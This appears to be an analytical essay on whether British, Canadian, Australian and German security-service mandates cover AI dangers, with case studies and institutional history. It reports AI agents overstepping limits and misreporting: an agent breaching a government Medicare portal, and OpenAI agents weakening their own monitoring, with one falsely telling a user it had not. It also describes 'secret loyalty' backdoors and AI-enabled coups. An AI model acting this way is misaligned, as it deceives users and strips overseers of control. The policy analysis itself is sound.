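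The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the government's response, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It found that the government had well-designed and tested procedures for malicious cyber activity, but that these were not designed to identify and respond to a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the incident was novel, or how novel it was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. This is a weakness in the argument from intent, which assumes that some body is responsible for hazards, because here officials had trouble even recognising that the incident was unusual.

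Ministers nevertheless responded in much the way the argument supports. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that they plan a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents to the government quickly. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects had been minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". He did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

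The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's AI model does harm and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it. A prosecutor would not have to prove that either the model or the company intended anything. Legislators could likewise write a security service's mandate to refer to what developers do or neglect to do, but nobody in the Australian government appears to have proposed that.

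ASIO had no visible part in the review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists the bodies that worked on it with PM&C: the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence agency), the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. ASIO's absence suggests that the government saw the breach as a matter of cybersecurity and AI safety rather than spying, though it isn't a legal ruling.

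The wording of ASIO's statute supports the same conclusion. Foreign interference requires a link to a foreign power, and OpenAI is a private company that was not acting for one. The agent damaged nothing, so there was no sabotage. "Espionage" fits best, because the agent secretly took non-public information from a government computer. But the word suggests that somebody wants the secrets, and OpenAI had asked only for research on medical spending.

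The same breach would be a closer question under Canadian law, and the answer would depend on the phrase "foreign influenced." The list covers foreign influenced activities that are clandestine and harm Canada's interests, and it doesn't specify that the influence must come from a government. An American company gave the agent its task, and the agent entered without anyone's knowledge. But CSIS would normally look for a foreign state in such a case, and a judge might well agree that the paragraph requires one.

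In Britain the answer would depend on whether "national security" was at stake, and so on how much harm the agent could have done. A breach that exposed some health statistics is too slight to qualify. If an agent had reached the controls of the power grid by the same route, a Home Secretary could easily find a real possibility of harm to the country, even if nobody had intended it.

CSIS and ASIO also have a function that doesn't depend on their lists of threats. At the request of ministers, each may collect foreign intelligence inside its own country about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreigners, including foreign companies. A Canadian minister could use this function to learn what OpenAI's agents can do, as long as the request related to defence or international affairs, but couldn't use it to learn about a developer incorporated in Toronto.

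### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents had weakened the systems it uses to detect their misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told a user that it had not weakened them. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

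The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI built the agents and could study what they had done. If it can't establish their purpose, a security service applying a legal test of purpose from outside is unlikely to do better.

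The incidents do not fall within a mandate just because AI researchers sometimes call such behaviour "sabotage". The agents interfered with their own developer's software, on the developer's own systems, and no foreign power or political cause was involved. No other item in the Canadian, Australian or German mandates fits. MI5 would have to argue that weakened monitoring created a real possibility of harm to Britain. That argument might be persuasive for a system able to attack essential services, but these two incidents alone are weak evidence of such a possibility.

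If an OpenAI employee had switched off the same monitors for a foreign intelligence service, the technical effect could have been identical, but the case would fall within all four mandates.

### A dangerous system that breaks no law

Suppose a company is training a system that several of its own safety staff think could escape human control. The company has complied with every law that applies to it and has no foreign backer or political aim. Its managers sincerely believe the staff are wrong.

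The staff's opinion is evidence of danger, perhaps very good evidence, but it doesn't show that the company has any purpose the Canadian, Australian or German lists recognise. CSIS could not investigate the company under its main authority merely because an accident there might kill many people. The company's aim is to make sales, and the German statute protects the existence of the Federation only against efforts aimed at harming it.

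MI5 has more room to act. A Home Secretary who had the staff's warnings and a supporting assessment from AISI could argue that the project endangered national security, and after *Rehman* a court would be slow to disagree. The company could object that the same reasoning could cover any dangerous industry, from chemical plants to aviation. Lord Slynn's warning that not every reason for a minister's decision is a matter of national security would support that objection.

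British law also treats developers differently depending on where they are. MI5 could rely on its economic function if the company were in California, but not if it were doing identical work in London. Parliament surely did not have AI laboratories in mind when it drew this line in 1989, and the line makes little sense as a way of dividing the risk.

### Threats with people behind them

The remaining cases involve people who intend harm, and they are easier.

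All four services may investigate a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen because of what he is trying to do, even though the chatbot changes what he might achieve and perhaps how investigators find him. His motive does matter. If he wanted to poison people for money, he would fall outside the Canadian, Australian and German lists, and MI5 could only act in support of the police.

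A foreign state that steals a model's weights is committing espionage, which all four statutes cover in some form. The position is different if a rival company steals them for itself. German law requires a foreign power, and the other three services would have to decide whether one firm spying on another counts as "espionage" under their statutes. If the rival were abroad and the loss severe, MI5 could rely on its economic function instead.

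The third case is a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. Their starting point is that people who take over a government have always needed help from many others, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. AI systems that could do the work of those people would remove that obstacle.

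They describe several ways this might happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at a developer could build a *secret loyalty* into a model, so that it appears to serve everyone but advances one person's interests when it can. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computers. The plotters might be company executives, military officers or ministers.

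In all of these the AI system does what somebody wants. A coup of this kind is therefore misuse, and the statutes were written with something like it in mind. British law covers actions intended to overthrow parliamentary democracy. The German definition of an effort against the democratic order also fits well, and would cover the plotters even if they committed no crime. Canadian law requires covert unlawful acts or an aim of violent overthrow, so it might not cover a leader who took over openly by stretching emergency laws. In Australia, whether the law covered a coup without bloodshed would depend on whether the plotters did "unlawful harm" for a political end.

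The practical difficulties are greater than the legal ones. MI5 works under the Home Secretary's authority, which is a problem if the Home Secretary is part of the plot. A secret loyalty in a model would also be hard to recognise. If a model begins to hide things from its developer, investigators may assume that training went wrong when an engineer caused the behaviour deliberately. If the security service waits for proof of human intent before it investigates, it may never find the engineer.

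### How the cases come out

No court or official appears to have ruled on how these statutes apply to the six cases, so the readings in the table are the author's analysis. They assume each case happens in the country concerned or affects it, and they exclude the foreign-intelligence functions of CSIS and ASIO. The German column uses the law before the November 2026 reform.

| Case | Britain | Canada | Australia | Germany | What decides it |
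|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist seeks a chatbot's help with a pathogen | Yes: terrorism | Yes: serious violence for a political, religious or ideological objective | Yes: politically motivated violence | Yes: a politically determined effort | Clear |
| A foreign state steals a model's weights | Yes: espionage | Yes: espionage | Yes: espionage | Yes: activity for a foreign power | Clear |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal | Probably not: the harm was too slight | Possibly: the agent's task came from a foreign company | Probably not: no foreign power and no damage | No: no political purpose or foreign power | "National security" in Britain, "foreign influenced" in Canada, "espionage" in Australia |
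| OpenAI agents weaken the company's monitoring | Doubtful: requires a real possibility of harm to the country | No: no listed activity | No: no listed activity | No: no political purpose | "National security" in Britain; elsewhere a new law |
| A company lawfully trains a system its staff think dangerous | Arguable; stronger if the company is abroad | No: no listed activity | No: no listed activity | No: no effort against the state | "National security" or "actions" in Britain; elsewhere a new law |
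| Insiders plan to use AI to seize the government | Yes: intended to overthrow democracy | Yes, if they act covertly and unlawfully or plan violence | Yes, if they use violence or "unlawful harm" | Yes: an effort against the democratic order | Clear, except for some bloodless coups |

The lists of threats in Canadian, Australian and German law already cover people who use AI for spying or political violence. To cover dangerous but lawful projects as well, legislators would have to do more than add "artificial intelligence" to the lists. They would need an item that describes a result regardless of anyone's purpose, such as people losing control of a system able to cause mass casualties. They would then have to explain why an accident at an AI company belongs on the list when an accident at a chemical plant does not.

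## How earlier dangers entered and left the remit

The only function Parliament has added to MI5's statute since 1989 is a role against serious crime, in 1996. Within ten years MI5 had stopped nearly all of that work. Most other changes in what MI5 does happened because ministers moved responsibilities between organisations, managers moved staff, or terrorist attacks changed priorities.

| Date | Change | What brought it about |
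|---|---|---|
| 1980s to early 1990s | MI5 winds down its work against subversion | A shrinking threat and decisions inside MI5 |
| Early 1990s | MI5 takes up counter-proliferation | The end of the Cold War, under the existing mandate |
| 1992 | MI5 takes the lead against Irish republican terrorism in Great Britain | A ministerial decision |
| 1996 | MI5 begins to support the police against serious crime | A statute |
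| 2006 | MI5 suspends that support | Pressure from terrorism and a new crime agency |
| 2016 | The National Cyber Security Centre opens inside GCHQ | A new unit |
| 2022 | Ministers begin screening investments in AI and other sensitive fields | A statute passed in 2021 |
| 2023 | The National Protective Security Authority opens inside MI5 | A new unit, replacing a narrower one |

### Subversion and terrorism

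During the Cold War MI5 kept records on communists and others it suspected of wanting to overthrow parliamentary democracy. The historian Christopher Andrew, in *Since the Cold War*, quotes its report to the Home Secretary that this threat "reached a new low" between 1989 and 1991. In 1992 MI5 stopped recording the ordinary members of subversive organisations. The decline had begun in the early 1980s, according to *Intelligence, Security and the Law*, a speech on MI5's website, which describes the remaining work as a tiny fraction of what it had been ten years earlier. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that subversion took up 5 per cent of MI5's effort, citing the service's first published brochure about itself.

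Parliament wrote the passage about overthrowing democracy into the 1989 Act when the work it described was already disappearing. The passage is still in the Act, so MI5 could return to that work without asking Parliament. The same passage would cover a group plotting to seize power with AI.

Much of the freed effort went to counter-terrorism. Andrew, in *Terrorist threat in the 1980s*, records that MI5 set up its first branch devoted entirely to terrorism in 1984, five years before it had a statute. In the four years to 1994, the share of its effort going to terrorism doubled, while the share going to counter-espionage halved.

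One important part of the field still belonged to the police. MI5 led intelligence work on loyalist and international terrorism, and on Irish republican terrorism overseas, but the Metropolitan Police Special Branch led on republican terrorism in Great Britain. It had done so since the Fenian bombings of the nineteenth century, which the new Home Secretary, Kenneth Clarke, called an accident of history. Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, shows Clarke announcing on 8 May that MI5 would take over. (Andrew gives the year as 1991, evidently by mistake.)

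The IRA had given reason to act in February 1991, when it fired a mortar bomb into the garden of Downing Street during a cabinet meeting. There was also spare capacity, which a Home Office source quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *British Spy-Catchers Set Sights on Domestic Terrorism* described as "a peace dividend arising from the end of the cold war".

The opposition spokesman, Barry Sheerman, objected that a former head of MI6 had twice reviewed the question and both times advised giving MI5 only a limited, subordinate role. He also pointed out that MI5 could not arrest anyone and had little experience of preparing court evidence. Clarke replied that arrests and evidence would stay with the police. He needed no vote, because terrorism was already in the Act and he was only changing which organisation took the lead. When another MP asked for consultation before such major changes,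 Clarke welcomed talks but made clear he would not consult the opposition before each decision.

MI5 later took the lead on extreme right-wing terrorism as well. In his annual speech, *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021*, McCallum (2021) said that this had happened just over a year before. Extreme right-wing terrorism already accounted for one in five counter-terrorist investigations in Great Britain.

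### Serious crime

The 1989 Act did not cover ordinary crime. Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and civil liberties, reported in *Turf war* (1995) that MI5 was bidding to replace the National Criminal Intelligence Service as the lead intelligence agency for the police. MI5 again had staff to spare because the IRA had declared a ceasefire the year before.

Parliament gave MI5 only a supporting role. The *Security Service Act 1996* also required MI5 to agree how it would work with the police, and to do so with a present or former chief officer chosen by the Home Secretary. According to Statewatch's *MI5*, the Home Secretary chose the head of the National Criminal Intelligence Service. MI5 therefore had to work through the organisation it had hoped to displace.

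MI5 also needed a new power for this function. Earlier law had barred ministers from issuing warrants for MI5 to enter or interfere with property in Britain in crime cases. The 1996 Act let ministers issue these warrants if the suspected offence involved violence, large financial gain or many people acting together, or if an adult with no criminal record could expect at least three years in prison for it. With such a warrant, MI5 officers could hide a microphone in a drug importer's house.

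Crime work never became a large part of MI5's business. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2005–2006* (2006), by the parliamentarians who oversee the agencies, puts it at about 2 per cent of MI5's resources in 2004–05. International terrorism had grown from about a third of the service's effort in 2002–03 to 52 per cent. MI5 had suspended most of its crime work by the time the Serious Organised Crime Agency opened in April 2006, and then suspended the rest. It promised to keep working with the new agency where resources allowed.

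The work ended even though MI5's budget grew. MI5's *The rise of the Islamist terrorist threat* puts its staff at about 2,000 at the time of the September 2001 attacks and about 3,600 in 2010–11. The government had provided the extra money because of terrorism.

Parliament has never repealed the crime function, and has updated its wording to mention the National Crime Agency, which now leads this work. The statute still reads as though fighting serious crime were one of MI5's regular jobs. If Parliament gave MI5 a function concerning AI, MI5 could likewise stop regular work on it after the next large terrorist attack, while the function stayed in law.

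Officials can also alter a function by deciding what it means. The Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2005 that government departments had no common definition of the "economic well-being" the agencies were supposed to safeguard. Sir Richard Mottram, who co-ordinated intelligence for the government, told the committee that a definition would add little. He preferred to have the agencies concentrate on specific aspects of energy or financial services that interested policymakers. Officials reviewed these requirements every year, so what the function covered could change without an amendment to the Act.

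### New technologies and familiar adversaries

Counter-proliferation means stopping hostile states and terrorists from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. MI5 took up this work after the Cold War, and in 1993 counter-proliferation and counter-espionage together used a quarter of its resources. The 1989 Act doesn't mention such weapons, but its open-ended term "national security" and its reference to agents of foreign powers were broad enough to cover the work. MI5 was concerned with who was trying to buy the ingredients, while safety inspectors remained responsible for the danger that a British chemical works might leak them.

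For computer networks, the question was which agency should protect them. In 2006, one body attached to MI5 advised on protecting buildings and staff, another advised on protecting electronic systems, and a branch of GCHQ also advised on information security. MI5 later merged its two bodies into the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI). In March 2016, the UK government's *New National Cyber Security Centre set to bring UK expertise together* announced that a single authority, the NCSC, would open that October. Computer Weekly reported that it combined the cyber work of GCHQ and CPNI with two smaller units, including the national computer emergency response team. All of that team's staff had moved to the NCSC by the time the responsible minister, Gummer (2016), told Parliament that the team would close. Ministers put the NCSC inside GCHQ, so MI5 lost some of its protective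 work to GCHQ.

The NCSC comes closer than MI5 to dealing with hazards. Its original objectives included finding and fixing "systemic vulnerabilities", and flaws in widely used software are usually unintentional. But the NCSC cares about such flaws mainly because an attacker might exploit them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and grounded flights around the world. The NCSC said this was not a malicious attack, and warned the public that criminals were using the confusion to send fraudulent emails.

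MI5's remaining protective work expanded to cover more kinds of organisation. CPNI had mostly advised the operators of power stations and other essential services. In *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (November 2022), McCallum said that it had to reach a wider audience and would need a different name. The National Protective Security Authority replaced it on 13 March 2023. The Home Office's *National Protective Security Authority begins work* (2023) lists technology start-ups and universities among those the new body would advise, and gives the theft of research by foreign states as a main reason for creating it.

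McCallum explained the change that June in a lecture at Glasgow University. He said the authority aimed to reach at least ten times as many customers within two years (McCallum, 2023, *Maths and MI5*). He named AI among the fields of research that would interest hostile states. When he discussed the hazards of the technology itself, he talked about accuracy, fairness and the government's white paper on regulation. In 2023, then, he regarded the theft of AI research as work for MI5 and badly behaved AI as a problem for society at large. His 2025 remarks about systems that evade human control departed from this view.

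MI5's closest allies shared this outlook. On 17 October 2023 the heads of the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, appeared together in public for the first time, at Stanford University in California. They published five principles to help companies protect their inventions. MI5's *Five Eyes launch drive to secure innovation* (2023) quotes McCallum's view that states leading in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology would have "the power to shape all our futures". RUSI's *Clear Five-Eyed Focus Needed on Communist Espionage and Subterfuge* says bluntly that the meeting was about Chinese spying. A year later the five countries issued joint guidance for technology companies, which ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024) describes as protection from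 threats, "particularly those from nation-state actors". None of this dealt with what an AI system might do by itself, although governments discussed that at Bletchley Park two weeks after the Stanford meeting.

### Screening investments in AI

A foreign state that wants an AI company's technology can sometimes buy the company. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, lets ministers examine and block such purchases. The UK government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024) explains how the Act works. Anyone acquiring control of a company that does specified work in one of 17 fields, including AI, must notify the government and wait for approval. Such a deal is void if completed without approval. Ministers can also "call in" a deal in any other part of the economy for closer examination if they reasonably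 suspect a risk to national security.

Ministers rarely stop a deal. The Investment Security Unit, which is part of the Cabinet Office rather than MI5, received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that 95.6 per cent of the acquisitions reviewed went ahead without further action, and that Chinese investments attracted particular scrutiny. According to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), ministers issued nine final orders, which impose conditions on a deal or forbid it, and prohibited one acquisition.

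In March 2026 the government announced changes to the definition of AI that determines which deals must be notified, to reduce the number of low-risk cases. Irwin Mitchell's *National Security and Investment Regime (NSI) Reforms* says the new definition would leave out consumer AI and ordinary business use, and distinguish companies that develop AI from those that only use it. This is sensible for a law about ownership, because a supermarket that uses a chatbot to answer complaints has little that a foreign intelligence service would want.

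But the Act applies only when control of a company or asset changes hands. It gives ministers a strong power over who may own an AI laboratory, but they cannot use it to control what an existing owner builds there. If a British developer trains a much more dangerous system without changing owners, it has nothing to notify under the Act.

### Disease and climate change

In all these cases MI5 or its partners were dealing with a new tool, a new target or a different adversary. McCallum drew the boundary of MI5's remit in 2021, when he said that most false information was not the work of foreign spies. MI5 had a "focused role" in detecting the particularly damaging part that foreign states produced, he said, and the country as a whole would have to become more resilient to the rest. MI5's responsibility for a false rumour about a vaccine could therefore depend on who had started it, even if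 the harm was the same.

American intelligence agencies have worked on epidemics and climate change, though usually nobody causes either deliberately. The National Center for Medical Intelligence, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, is part of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US armed forces. It grew out of the army's medical intelligence work in the Second World War and took its present name in 2008. Its analysts follow outbreaks, environmental dangers and the state of hospitals in other countries, so that commanders know what their troops might catch and who could treat them. They also study foreign research that might lead to biological weapons.

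The centre's record in the Covid-19 pandemic shows what such work can achieve. Newsweek reported that on 25 February 2020 the centre warned that the new coronavirus was likely to become a pandemic within thirty days. The World Health Organization declared one fifteen days later. Other press reports said the centre had warned of an outbreak in Wuhan in November 2019, but its director publicly denied that any such assessment existed. The February warning was sound and somewhat early. Closing airports and ordering masks were outside the centre's remit and authority.

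Britain applied counter-terrorism methods to the same pandemic. In May 2020 ministers announced a Joint Biosecurity Centre, modelled on the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which sits in MI5 and sets the national terrorism threat level. Security officials helped to set up the new centre, and its first two heads came from Home Office counter-terrorism and the NCSC. But it belonged to the health department, and in 2021 it became part of the new UK Health Security Agency, where doctors and epidemiologists were in charge of it.

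Climate change had a less secure place in the remit. The CIA opened its Center on Climate Change and National Security in September 2009. The agency said the centre would study the security effects of problems such as rising seas, migration and competition for natural resources, and leave climate science to others. It would also help decide which satellite images the government could release to scientists. Within weeks Senator John Barrasso tried to end its funding, arguing that the CIA should be watching terrorists. He failed, but in 2012 the CIA confirmed that it had closed the centre and moved the work to an office dealing with economic and energy questions.

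Outsiders can't easily judge what the centre achieved, because in 2011 the CIA refused a request for its studies, saying they were classified. One product, the 2012 report *Climate and Social Stress*, is public. The CIA commissioned it from the US National Research Council, which advised the agencies to watch for places where extreme weather might overwhelm a government's ability to cope. Interest in the subject has since depended heavily on who was president. American agencies published a joint assessment of climate change and security in 2021, under Joe Biden, and left the subject out of their annual threat assessment in 2025, under Donald Trump.

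An intelligence organisation can keep responsibility for a hazard for decades, as the medical centre and its predecessors have. But the centre is a military body with a foreign focus, and it is responsible for assessing disease, not controlling it. It has also had a dependable customer, because armies always need to know what might make their soldiers ill. The climate centre had no such customer. None of these cases involves a domestic security service taking lasting charge of a hazard, and there is no example in MI5's history since the Cold War.

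One possible reason is that people trained to find enemies lose interest when there isn't one. Another is that other bodies are usually better qualified to handle these hazards. Public health agencies understood viruses and climate scientists understood the atmosphere long before the security services got involved, and secret sources added little to what they knew. The second explanation fits the climate centre and the Joint Biosecurity Centre rather well. It fits AI less well, because much of the important evidence about advanced systems is inside private companies that may not want to share it.

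## What British intelligence agencies say and do about advanced AI

In the year between McCallum's first warning about uncontrolled AI and his announcement of the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), members of the House of Lords repeatedly quoted the warning to ministers. The ministers usually answered by describing the work of AISI, which has no power to compel anyone.

### McCallum's speech of October 2025

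McCallum came to AI near the end of a speech about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He said MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, and that the number of people under investigation for helping hostile states had risen by 35 per cent in a year. He first discussed AI as a tool. Would-be terrorists were trying to use it for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks. He said MI5 also used it, to search thousands of pictures for one showing a gun, or to find a phrase in suspects' messages that revealed an assassination plot.

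He turned to AI systems that act on their own only after that, saying he would choose his words carefully. He said MI5 needed to "scope out the next frontier" and described the risks as "potential future risks" that called for "thinking deeply, today". He said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, and closed the passage with "We're on the case."

McCallum's words, taken literally, committed MI5 only to thinking about autonomous AI. He announced no unit, budget or investigation for it, although earlier in the speech he announced a new centre to deal with vulnerable young people drawn towards terrorism. He did not claim that the law already made such systems MI5's responsibility, or ask Parliament to change the law. He also did not explain how MI5, GCHQ and AISI would share the work.

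Some press coverage went further. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies "have begun work on tackling" the risk from rogue AI. The phrase "on the case" partly supports that reading, but scoping out a problem is a much earlier step than tackling it.

### Questions in Parliament

The first official response came from the Home Office. A peer had asked what the government made of McCallum's remarks. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer of 5 November, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson replied that AI strengthened national security but that its "misuse or loss of control poses serious risks". He therefore gave loss of control the same standing as misuse, which McCallum had not quite done. Hanson said that his department was working with the intelligence agencies, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research, to assess threats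 and shape policy. Part of that work was to make AI systems follow human values and their operators' intentions. (He called AISI by its old name, almost nine months after ministers had changed it.)

On 8 January 2026, peers briefly debated the warning in a Lords committee room, where they can speak but do not vote. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted McCallum's sentence in a question about what the government was doing to keep the development of advanced AI "safe and controllable" (Hansard, 2026).

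Fairfax went much further than McCallum. He called the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the most pressing issue facing humanity. He said MI5's warning followed one from Nobel laureates, scientists and the heads of AI companies, who had asked governments to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. Fairfax wanted it to be *the* global priority, because the leading companies were racing one another. According to Hansard, he thanked ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, for helping him prepare the speech. McCallum had not mentioned superintelligence or extinction, but people who worried about both could now cite the head of MI5.

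In reply, the minister agreed that advanced AI was "more than just a technical matter" and had become relevant to national security, the economy and public safety. According to Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), the minister interpreted McCallum's message as one of responsibility, not panic or science fiction, and said that AI systems must work at a scale and speed that people can control.

Two weeks later, Lord Pitkeathley asked how the government was preparing for the dangers described in analyses such as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and humans soon lose control of them. Lord Leong, for the government, began his answer with AISI's research and the tools it builds (Hansard, 2026). In another exchange, on superintelligent AI, the government said that existing regulators would deal with AI, informed by AISI's findings. A peer responded by quoting McCallum again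 (Hansard).

Ministers had good reason to talk about AISI, because its staff tested the most capable models, while MI5 had so far promised only to think about the issue. But in their answers, ministers did not explain what MI5 itself was supposed to contribute.

### From future systems to "an actor"

By the time McCallum gave his next annual speech, on 13 October 2026, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government website. The same day, OpenAI told a committee of British MPs that it could not rule out further revelations of this kind, Constantin reports.

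In 2025 McCallum introduced AI as "one last risk". In 2026 journalists treated it as a main theme, and Reuters included it in the headline *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). In his 2026 remarks, McCallum said people had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are" and able to out-think them. He also named the alignment problem, researchers' term for the difficulty of preventing misalignment.

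In 2025 he had spoken of "systems" that might evade control. Intelligence officers normally use "actor" for a state, group or person who decides what to do, so his change to that word puts AI in the same category as the adversaries MI5 already investigates. By naming alignment, he also acknowledged that the danger could lie in a system's own aims, even if its user meant well. He was describing a lack of experience, though, and did not claim that such a machine already existed or was working against Britain.

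His more concrete warnings were about people misusing AI. A year earlier, would-be terrorists had been trying to use AI, and MI5 had now "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. He said AI was "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks, and could tailor propaganda to each reader. He worried most about a misuse that had not happened yet. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports that he feared AI might change what was possible with biological weapons.

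Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, spoke in similar terms on 5 December 2026 at the Doha Forum, an international conference in Qatar. Her first public speech, a year earlier, was about human agency and the choices people make about the forces shaping their world (Metreweli, 2025). She was more urgent in Doha, where she said that the peril from AI was real and that countries urgently needed mechanisms to stop its capabilities from surging beyond human control, according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) quotes her on "potentially catastrophic risks".

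The specific dangers Metreweli listed, like McCallum's, involved people misusing AI. She said MI6 was tracking the risk that rogue actors would use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack national infrastructure and the cryptography on which the world economy depends. Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026) adds that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to press for a global agreement on AI. Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reports that she also asked countries, businesses and individuals to prepare for a period of cyber disruption.

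She also said of MI6, "we're with the labs". MI6's statute, the Intelligence Services Act 1994, lets it obtain information about the "actions or intentions" of persons outside the British Islands when national security requires it. Nearly all the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so on paper MI6 has a clearer claim than MI5 to take an interest in what they are building, whether or not anyone at those companies means harm. Her phrase suggests friendly contact with companies, but it does not rule out spying on some of them, which she would be very unlikely to have mentioned in Doha.

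### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

McCallum said the job of AITAC's experts, who come from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, was to "separate the bluster from the realities". Constantin notes that AITAC is the third centre of its kind in MI5, after those for terrorism and state threats.

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) opened in 2003, months after the Bali bombings raised doubts about how well British agencies judged and passed on warnings. Police officers, intelligence officers and civil servants work there on loan from their own organisations. They read the same intelligence and agree on one assessment. JTAC's head reports to the director general of MI5. JTAC sets the national threat level, on a five-step scale from low to critical, without needing a minister's approval. The Joint State Threats Assessment Team has done comparable work since 2017 on espionage, sabotage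 and other hostile acts by foreign governments.

Asked how AITAC would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views. For example, suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. AISI's testers might report that it is far better than the last one, while the NCSC might expect it to help defenders as much as attackers, and the National Crime Agency might observe that the criminals it follows are still using older, free models. All three could be right, and a minister would still not know how worried to be. AITAC's staff could debate these views first and send the minister one answer.

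The centre therefore judges how serious a danger is, while ministers still decide what to do about it. McCallum had described the same division in 2025 when speaking about China, saying that policy choices were for government, "informed by expert security advice".

A single answer is most useful when the disagreement is about facts that the staff can check. Well-informed scientists disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, and secret intelligence is unlikely to resolve that. An assessment that gave ministers one agreed figure would hide the disagreement from them.

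The two older centres each cover a kind of adversary, whereas AITAC covers a technology that any adversary might use. A terrorist who plans an attack with a chatbot could interest both JTAC and AITAC, and a foreign government that steals a model's weights could interest both AITAC and the state threats team. Neither of the older centres would cover an AI system that escapes control with nobody directing it. If AITAC doesn't cover that case either, everything it studies already belongs to some other organisation, and its contribution is to bring their work together.

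It is unclear whether the centre's remit includes misalignment, and the government does not appear to have published terms of reference. McCallum announced the centre in the same speech in which he spoke of an out-thinking "actor" and of alignment. AISI, which lends the centre experts, studies how to keep AI systems under control, but it also studies whether models could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, so its involvement is weak evidence that the centre covers misalignment. The word "threat" in the centre's name doesn't settle the question either, because many officials use it only for deliberate harm.

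Section 2 of the Security Service Act requires MI5's director general to ensure that the service obtains only the information it needs for its functions. AITAC's staff are plainly within those functions when they ask AISI how a model might help a terrorist. But they have to rely on a broad reading of "national security" if they ask for test results on a model that hides its abilities from its developer and no suspect or foreign state is involved.

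AITAC probably needed no legislation, since ministers set up JTAC without any. Its budget and staff size do not appear to be public. It will have to compete for money and attention inside MI5, which according to McCallum now devotes more resources to hostile states than it did during the Cold War.

The public may never see any of AITAC's work. JTAC's threat level has been public since 2006, but the reasoning behind it stays secret. The team for state threats doesn't publish a threat level at all. AITAC could follow either example. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to MI5, and it exempts information that other departments have received from MI5. AISI is part of an ordinary government department and publishes much of its research, so outside scientists can read and dispute it. They will be able to do that with an AITAC assessment only if someone decides to release it.

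### AISI and the division of labour

AISI grew out of a small government taskforce on advanced AI. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as AI's use in weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

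The new name brought AISI closer to the security agencies but did not change its legal position. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no statute of its own. Ministers said in 2024 that they intended to give it one, but had not done so when peers debated McCallum's warning in January 2026. AISI needs developers' permission to test models before release, and they can refuse. This arrangement can work well. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, two models made by Anthropic, and had used it to identify risks in advance.

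AISI is the only part of the British government with regular access to unreleased models, and that access depends on the companies' trust. Lending staff to a centre inside MI5 could strain that trust somewhat, because a developer may be less willing to show government scientists an embarrassing test result if it could end up in an intelligence file.

| Body | Where it sits | Its part in the work on AI |
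|---|---|---|
| AITAC | MI5 | Combines what the others know into one assessment for the government |
| AISI | DSIT | Tests models with developers' consent; studies misuse and ways to keep AI under control |
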